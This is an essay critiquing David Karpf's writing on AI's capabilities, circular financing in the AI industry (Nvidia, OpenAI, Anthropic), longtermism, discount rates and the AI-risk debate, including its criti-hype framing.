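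Karpf was right about the AI tools available when he wrote. Two months after he wrote that AI couldn't replace an accountant, the best agent failed at 39 freelance projects in 40. Today's best agent still fails at more than half of them. The results also don't prove that scale was all AI needed, since companies changed how the models work as well as making them bigger. Altman's largest promises remain unfulfilled, although his forecast of superintelligence isn't due yet, since a thousand days from "The Intelligence Age" is June 2027.

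Karpf changed his approach when coding agents improved. These programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, write and run software on their own. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said they "basically didn't work" before December 2025 and basically had since (reposted in Willison, 2026). Karpf admitted that he hadn't tried Claude Code. In January 2026 he assumed, for the sake of argument, that the enthusiasts were right about it and asked what would follow.

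His example came from Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had asked Claude Code for a business that would earn $1,000 a month without any work from him. It ran for an hour and fourteen minutes and built a website selling sets of 500 prompts for $39. Karpf pointed out that everybody else could do the same. Soon millions of identical sites would be competing for the same number of buyers, and the $1,000 would vanish. He feared something similar in science. The political scientist Henry Farrell had described research suggesting that AI helps scientists' careers while narrowing what they study. This is the best argument Karpf has made about AI, because it gets stronger as models become more capable. But he leaves out the benefit to buyers, who get a useful program for almost nothing if competition wipes out the profit on it.

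In *You Can't Make Me Vibecode*, from February, Karpf doubted that the public would care about vibecoding, which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. In 1999 the novelist Neal Stephenson had compared the free operating system Linux to a free tank offered next to Microsoft's station wagon. Linux went on to run much of the web, but most people never wanted to use it themselves. When Karpf asked his students what they would like to vibecode, no one raised a hand at first. Then one suggested an app to organize her closet, like the one in the film *Clueless*, before deciding that she would rather download it. In April the journalist Matthew Yglesias likewise wrote, in a post that Willison preserved, that he wanted software companies to use AI and sell him the results.

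Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that 81% of 1,260 social scientists had tried chatbots for research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. The low adoption of agents could support Karpf's view, but the survey ran in February and March, so if Karpathy's dates are right, the tools had worked for only two or three months. A bigger problem with the Linux analogy is that Linux could change ordinary people's computing only if they chose to install it, while an employer can give a freelancer's work to an AI whether or not anyone involved wants to vibecode.

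By March Karpf was conceding a good deal about his own profession. The subtitle of *Can AI Replace Social Science Researchers?* (2026) answers with a flat no, but he accepts that Claude Code has become good at producing journal articles, and that the article is probably dead as the main unit of academic work. He says good riddance, because articles are only how universities keep score, and a researcher whom Claude Code can outdo must have stopped asking interesting questions. He had given up on most peer-reviewed articles well before AI could write them, so he did not adopt this view in response to AI. He would also use Claude himself for work like ranking political blogs, which he did by hand in 2007 until his father, who used to build databases, automated it. His argument is weaker because he offers no test of whether an AI can ask an interesting question. By November he was conceding more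 about AI in general when he talked to Riley.

### The Nvidia deals and the Enron comparison

Karpf's financial argument doesn't depend on the technology failing. In *The AI economy is full of financial gimmicks* (2025), he asks how much of the money in AI is real. When investors paid $2 billion for a sixth of Thinking Machines, a startup with no product, the company was nominally worth $12 billion but had only $2 billion to spend. When a cloud company invests $1 billion in a startup that spends it all on that company's cloud services, people can count this as $2 billion of activity or none, depending on which figure suits their purpose.

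Two months later, in *It's Giving Enron*, Karpf wrote that the dot-com crash was partly a story about silly startups like Pets.com. It was also about telecom companies like Global Crossing, which laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed, and about Enron, the energy company that hid fraud behind very complicated accounts. He had thought the AI boom looked like the telecom story, but he changed his mind when Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's chips. He now thought the boom looked more like Enron.

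If the deal had gone through in full, Nvidia would have paid OpenAI $100 billion in cash for shares, and OpenAI would have spent the cash on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would have had its money back and could have reported $100 billion of sales. Karpf says the net financial impact is zero, which is true of the cash, but OpenAI would also have gained the chips and Nvidia the shares. Nvidia's gross margin is around 75%, so the chips might have cost it $25 billion to make. It would in effect have swapped $25 billion of manufacturing for $100 billion of OpenAI stock, and recorded a $75 billion gross profit without any money from an outside customer. The shares would be a superb investment if OpenAI thrived, but if it failed, they would be worthless and Nvidia would also lose a major customer.

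Nvidia backed away from the $100 billion. By early 2026 it was hinting at something closer to $20 billion, and Gary Marcus called circular financing "poised to collapse" in *Is the Great AI meltdown imminent?* (2026). But Nvidia found another way to support OpenAI in August, when it guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data center campus that OpenAI plans in Ohio, after considering roughly $250 billion, Fortune (2026) reported. A guarantee costs nothing unless the borrower gets into trouble, and it makes borrowing much cheaper. Startups financing data centers have paid as much as 15% interest, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6% to 9%, according to Fortune (2025). On $100 billion of debt, the gap between 15% and 9% is $6 billion a year.

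The danger is that Nvidia would probably have to pay just as demand for its chips was falling. Investors noticed. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that in July the cost of insuring Nvidia's bonds against default made its biggest jump within a day since active trading in that insurance began the previous November.

Enron is still the wrong comparison. Its executives concealed what the company owed, whereas Nvidia disclosed the $105 billion limit in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Karpf himself says the deals are not necessarily fraud, and without fraud they resemble Enron's mainly in being hard to follow. He often sends readers to Ed Zitron, one of the loudest critics of AI's finances, for the numbers, and Zitron rejected the comparison in Where's Your Ed At's *NVIDIA Isn't Enron*. Karpf's earlier comparison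 with the telecom boom was better. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their equipment, and suffered badly when those customers went bankrupt. In *What kind of AI bubble are we in?*, a reply to Karpf, Carrigan also prefers the telecom comparison, though he doubts that the bubble will bankrupt any of the big cloud companies and is less confident about OpenAI and Anthropic.

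Karpf also gets an important number wrong when he writes that AI spending accounts for about 40% of American economic activity. That would be around $12 trillion a year, many times what the whole industry spends. Estimates of this kind refer to AI's share of economic *growth*. He had made the same mistake in August, when he turned a quotation about growth into a claim that AI spending was bigger than all consumer spending.

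OpenAI's position is precarious even with the right numbers. By November 2025 it had committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft and $300 billion with Oracle, and it didn't hope to turn a profit until 2030, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* (2025). In 2026 the newsletter AI Daily Pulse put OpenAI's losses at about $14 billion a year. It also reported that Anthropic had made its first profit, $559 million on quarterly revenue of $10.9 billion, ahead of its 2028 target. In 2023 Karpf doubted that better office software could ever bring in $100 billion, and in 2025 he couldn't see how people paying $20 a month or less would cover the cost of the data centers. But at that quarter's rate Anthropic alone would take in almost $44 billion a year, much of it from businesses that pay far more than $20 a month, so his argument looks much stronger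 against OpenAI than against the industry.

Karpf has been right about the timing so far. In the summer of 2025, Zitron argued that the bubble was about to burst, and Karpf disagreed because too much of the financial system depended on keeping it going. By July 2026, OpenAI's valuation was around $750 billion, nearly five times what it had been when Karpf wrote for *The Atlantic*. The company had hoped to go public at a trillion dollars or more but postponed the sale, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). The blog also explains that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia have been counting the rising value of their stakes in AI companies as income, so they would have to report losses if OpenAI had to raise money at a lower price. Amazon recorded a gain of $9.5 billion on its share of Anthropic in one quarter of 2025.

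## Longtermism, effective altruism and AI risk

OpenAI and Anthropic were founded out of concern about AI as well as for money. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, describes OpenAI's founders as people who thought superhuman AI was near and didn't trust commercial companies to get it right. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to start Anthropic because they wanted to take the danger more seriously. Many people in these circles were longtermists, and in August 2022 Karpf argued in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* that their philosophy is dangerous. He was responding to the excerpts, profiles and interviews that came out ahead of *What We Owe the Future*, by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill.

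### The case for the far future

Effective altruism began with the idea that people should help strangers far away as much as those close to home, and should measure which charities help most. Mosquito nets, for example, may save more lives than projects that cost far more. Some of the movement's best-known philosophers later extended this concern to people in the distant future.

MacAskill's argument for longtermism has three premises, which the philosopher Michael Plant (2023) sets out in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*: future people count, there could be a lot of them, and we can make their lives go better. If the population stays about the same and humanity lasts another 500 million years, some 50 quadrillion people have yet to be born, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten. MacAskill concludes that improving the very long-run future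 is a key moral priority, though he doesn't insist in his book that it outranks every other. Most people already accept a little of this. For example, when governments bury nuclear waste, they try to protect people who will live thousands of years from now.

Longtermists worry most about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why by comparing three outcomes for a world of ten billion people: peace, a war that kills nine billion, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the last billion deaths matter more than the first nine billion because they also prevent every life that would have followed, though most people would guess that the first nine billion matter more.

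### The Jackpot and the clock

Karpf's title comes from two novels by William Gibson, *The Peripheral* and *Agency*, each set partly in the near future and partly in the far future. The Jackpot happens between those two periods. It is a slow disaster with no single cause, in which drought, crop failure, failing antibiotics and much else kill 80% of the world's people. The survivors' world is rich, artistic, full of working robots and notably empty. Karpf thinks longtermists would count the Jackpot as a small loss, because within a century or two the population would recover, the technology would still be there, and humanity would be closer than ever to settling the stars. He fears that billionaires who expect to be among the survivors will treat the Jackpot as "a promise, rather than a warning".

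The arithmetic supports Karpf. At today's population, the Jackpot would kill about 6.4 billion people, or one for every eight million of those 50 quadrillion. For someone who simply adds up lives, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would do nearly eight times as much good as preventing the Jackpot. Alexander suggests that MacAskill is thinking of something more like a 1% chance of affecting the far future. That is a fair answer to people who distrust tiny probabilities, but it strengthens Karpf's objection, because at 1% the far future counts for almost 80,000 times as much as the Jackpot.

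Karpf goes too far, though, when he says that longtermists needn't concern themselves with people living today. They count each of the 6.4 billion deaths as fully as any other death, and they would consider the Jackpot the worst thing that had ever happened, though not the worst that could happen. Karpf also chose a story in which civilization is sure to recover, and a longtermist facing a real Jackpot wouldn't have that assurance. MacAskill thinks humanity could probably rebuild even after losing 99% of its people, but he worries that survivors might not manage a second industrial revolution, because earlier generations have burned most of the coal that is easy to reach.

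Shortly before the pandemic, Karpf had made a similar argument about the 10,000 Year Clock, a giant clock proposed by the computer scientist Danny Hillis. It will tick once a year inside a mountain on Jeff Bezos's ranch in Texas and is meant to get visitors thinking in millennia. The project belongs to the Long Now Foundation, whose leading figures include two of the *WIRED* optimists, Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly. Hillis had also co-founded a company to speed up cancer research. When *WIRED* asked him in 2011 how he could justify working on the clock instead, he answered that it was more important than cancer and would make more difference to more people in the long run. Karpf, who has lost friends and relatives to cancer, would like a cure sooner. In 2018, the year assembly of the clock began, Hillis's company sold its assets without having developed a commercially viable product.

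The story is a good criticism of Hillis but a weaker one of MacAskill, and Karpf says the two movements only resemble each other. Effective altruists are known for asking how much good a donation does, and an art installation inside a billionaire's mountain would rank low by that measure.

Karpf's broader complaint is that talk of extinction gives people an excuse to ignore inequality, racism and climate change, none of which is likely to kill everyone. MacAskill says that even the worst plausible warming would leave parts of the world habitable, and Farrell thinks MacAskill treats a hotter Earth as a minor speed bump. But MacAskill's book also recommends fighting climate change, partly to leave some coal in the ground for any survivors who have to start again. Karpf's complaint is stronger on inequality because, as Plant points out, MacAskill never compares longtermism with rival priorities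 such as global poverty, so readers don't learn how much he would sacrifice in the present for the sake of the future.

### Broken glass

MacAskill asks his readers to imagine dropping a glass bottle on a hike. If a child might cut herself on the pieces, he says, it doesn't matter whether that happens in a week, a decade or a century, because "harm is harm".

Karpf thinks the delay does matter. If a child cut herself straight away, he would feel fully guilty. If the glass lay there for a century first, he would still feel some guilt, but he would also want to know why nobody had picked it up, and whether somebody had defunded the Park Service. Over time, he says, the responsibility passes "from me to us", and the question changes from how to live a moral life to how to govern a complex society.

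This is the most original argument in the essay, and it shows his training in political science. But it is about blame, and the child is hurt just as badly however many people share the blame. The argument also assumes that later generations can undo the harm, as they can by picking up broken glass. They can't reverse an extinction, and they will find it very hard to take carbon dioxide out of the air. An oil executive in 1990 could have used Karpf's reasoning to say that other people had decades to deal with climate change, and Karpf, a lifelong environmentalist, would surely not have accepted it. His point works best as a reason to look after the institutions that will have to do the cleaning up, something MacAskill also recommends.

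### Discounting the future

Karpf's alternative to longtermism is to apply a discount rate to the future, "one that increases over time", so that people count for less the later they live. At a constant annual rate *r*, a person *t* years away counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of a person today. Karpf doesn't suggest a figure, but even a low one has drastic effects. At 1% a year, a person 50 years away counts for about 0.61 of a person today, and one 750 years away for about 0.0006. If the population holds steady, MacAskill's 500 million years together count for only as much as a century at full value.

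It isn't clear what Karpf means by a rate that increases. He may mean only that the total discount grows the further ahead we look, which is true of any constant rate and fits his remark that we owe more to people 50 years away than to people 750 years away. Read literally, the phrase means that the annual rate itself rises. If it were 1% for the first 50 years and 2% after that, a person 750 years away would count for about 0.0000006 as much as someone alive today, a thousand times less than at a constant 1%. Economists who study the distant future more often argue for a rate that falls, so Karpf probably meant the total discount.

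Many philosophers object to that version too. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people in the future will probably be richer and a distant benefit may never arrive, but neither reason makes a person's pain matter less because it happens later. MacAskill compares distance in time to distance in space, and says that people matter even if they live thousands of years from now. The rule also looks strange when applied from the past, since at 1% a year, a Roman 2,000 years ago could have counted one contemporary as worth more than 400 million of us.

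Karpf answers that we treat the past the same way. Hardly anyone mourns the victims of the Black Death, which killed about half of Europe, and he says that the moral worth of past humans is "of course, effectively zero". This confuses their worth with our power to help them. We leave the plague's victims out of our plans because we can do nothing for them, but anyone who could have saved one of them in 1348 had good reason to. Some of what we do will affect future people. Grief is also a poor guide to moral worth, since most of us mourn a neighbor more than a stranger abroad without concluding that the stranger's life was worth less.

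There are better ways to reach Karpf's conclusion. Plant argues that the people of the far future are mostly hypothetical, because our choices affect who will exist. If a policy leads to Bob being born instead of Angela, it hasn't improved Angela's life, and it is odd to say that it has improved Bob's, since he wouldn't otherwise have existed. MacAskill judges outcomes by total wellbeing, so he can reply that the world is better if Bob is happier than Angela would have been. But that view implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Alexander, an otherwise friendly reviewer, refuses to accept that conclusion.

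Others doubt that anyone can predictably affect a future that distant. In her review of *What We Owe The Future*, Piper agrees with nearly all of the longtermist worldview but isn't convinced that MacAskill has any proposals that would matter on a cosmic timescale. She points out that GiveWell, which evaluates charities for effective altruists, has spent more than a decade estimating how cost-effective it is to give children deworming medicine and has only slightly narrowed its margin of error. When she asks people who work on clean water or cash transfers why they chose that over longtermist work, they usually say they don't think we can predictably help future people, and almost never that future people don't matter.

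Karpf came close to this argument in May 2025, when he reviewed Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*. In *Book Review*, he complains that longtermists try to make their claims look scientific by attaching probabilities that are "completely made up". He quotes Becker's example of the conclusion that AI safety research is trillions of times more cost-effective than preventing malaria. Becker says such results depend on very small probabilities for which longtermists have very little evidence. This is a better objection than a discount rate, because one can count future people in full and still question how anyone knows what would help them. It is weaker against MacAskill, who according to Piper doesn't believe in chasing one-in-a-billion chances.

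Karpf otherwise raves about the book and finds no fault with it. He admires Becker, who has a doctorate in astrophysics, for explaining ideas he considers farcical more clearly than their inventors do and then refuting them. He recommends the book partly as a way to avoid reading the Extropians, who hope to beat death by freezing bodies and uploading brains. That seems fair for the Extropians, but readers who relied on the book instead of reading MacAskill would miss the best criticism of him, which comes from people who read him closely.

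### Who pays for it

Karpf's angriest charge is that longtermism flatters the rich men who fund it. If trillions of lives depend on settling space and surviving AI, the owners of the rocket and AI companies are the most important people in history, and it hardly matters how Tesla treats its factory workers.

Some good evidence for this appeared soon afterwards. In October 2022, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* described the congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, a former member of an Oxford institute that studied humanity's long-term future. Flynn, who had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, lost despite $11 million in support from a political committee set up by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. A month after the article, Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, and the movement lost one of its biggest sources of money. Karpf has made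 surprisingly little of this. His December 2023 review of three books about the crash, *The chroniclers of the crypto collapse*, brought up Gibson's Jackpot again but didn't mention effective altruism.

An idea can be useful to billionaires and still be true. Billionaires also disagree about this one. Marc Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk" among the names used for a campaign against technology, which suggests that the idea doesn't simply serve technology investors. Karpf calls longtermists techno-optimists, but Piper says most of them are scared.

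Farrell is more careful about motives and has better evidence of influence. He thinks these ideas let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic present themselves as saving the world, but that most people who hold them are neither stupid nor unusually hypocritical. He concludes from private conversations that the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced chips mainly because officials expected AI to start improving itself soon. If he's right, longtermists and their allies helped shape one of the most important technology policies of the decade. The policy cost Nvidia a lot of business, so it served some powerful people at the expense of others.

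### AI risk without longtermism

In the 2022 essay, Karpf also said that longtermists were preparing for the "inevitable" arrival of AGI, despite an extremely strong argument, in his view, that it was nowhere close and might never exist. He thought that programs that could win at Go or write convincing text had no bearing on general intelligence. Progress since then has made "nowhere close" very hard to defend. Longtermism also never depended on AGI, since an engineered plague could end the human future too, and not all its supporters think an AI disaster is likely. In a footnote, MacAskill puts the chance of losing control of the future to AI at around 3% this century, though Piper says most longtermists are substantially more pessimistic.

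The most important counterargument to Karpf was published four months before his essay. In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, Alexander (2022) argued that people don't need to care about the year 30,000 to worry about AI. He cited researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2052. He wrote that "if you're under ~50, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". (Unaligned AI is AI whose goals conflict with what people want.) Matthew Yglesias likewise wrote in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that curbing existential risk seems important even without any big philosophical ideas.

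Karpf's discount rate barely weakens this argument. At 1% a year, a death ten years from now counts for 0.91 of a death today, and one 30 years from now for 0.74. If MacAskill's 3% is right and losing control would kill everyone, which it might not, the expected toll among people now alive would be about 240 million. Some effective altruists reply that longtermism still matters for deciding how much to spend on existential risks compared with other causes. That may be so, but a reader can reject longtermism entirely and still think AI is among the most urgent problems in the world. The case for urgency then depends on how likely the disaster is, and most of Karpf's essay isn't relevant to that.

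Karpf returned to the likelihood of AGI in March 2025, after the journalist Ezra Klein said it was probably imminent. In *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, Karpf admitted that Klein had sources he didn't, but said he doubted the prediction mainly because AGI would be so convenient. The Trump administration was dismantling federal agencies, and AGI might replace the missing staff. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said the world was going to miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI.

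Karpf traces this to the way venture capitalists think. They assume that AGI will exist in ten years, work out that it will need far more chips and energy, and invest in startups that might provide them. He doesn't object to that as a bet, but he thinks it's a terrible plan for a government, because science can't produce miracles by a deadline. He's right about this even if AI turns out to be as powerful as its makers hope, because a country that loses its air traffic controllers needs a working replacement on the day they leave.

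Convenience is a much weaker argument against AGI itself. It may be a reason to distrust Schmidt and Altman, who get to build what they wanted to build anyway. But Piper thinks humanity may make an irrecoverable mistake and die, which is not a convenient thing to believe. Karpf's explanation therefore fits only the hopes about AGI, though he treats the hopes and the fears as one story.

He has written little about these fears since. None of his post titles from mid-August 2025 to late June 2026 mentions longtermism, effective altruism or the danger of losing control of AI. In a January 2026 post, he considered what would follow if Claude Code was as good as people said, and in the subtitle he named the danger as "corrosion".

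### Criti-hype

In 2022 Karpf had dismissed the fears as criti-hype. Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, uses this term for criticism that accepts a technology's sales claims and warns about the consequences. For example, a critic who warns that an app will control everyone's mind is also telling advertisers that the app works. VICE interviewed Vinsel for a podcast that applied the idea to AI doom. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly argues that boosters and people who warn of extinction both reinforce a vision of AI as supremely capable. It points out that when OpenAI launched in 2015, the company said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do.

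Karpf used the term for people who assume that "today's AI" can do everything its promoters say. Some critics do assume that, but the term fit longtermists poorly, because they were mostly worried about systems that didn't exist yet. The faults of a 2022 chatbot therefore couldn't refute their warnings, though the warnings could still turn out to be wrong.

The charge also gets weaker as AI gains the abilities that people warned about. Karpf's list of the risks that worry longtermists included bioweapons. In August, Djajapranata (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Create Viruses. Should We Let It?* that scientists had used AI to create viruses not found in nature, and asked two ethicists about the medical benefits and the risks. A new virus needn't be dangerous, and terrorists may not be able to do what scientists can do in a laboratory, so this is far from proof that AI will cause a catastrophe.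 But it would now be a mistake to dismiss a warning about AI and new viruses just because it makes AI sound powerful.

Vinsel's idea is still useful for judging motives. A company can profit from a true warning about its own product, especially if the warning persuades governments that only a few responsible firms should be allowed to build it. Finding out whether a particular warning is hype, though, requires testing what the system can do.
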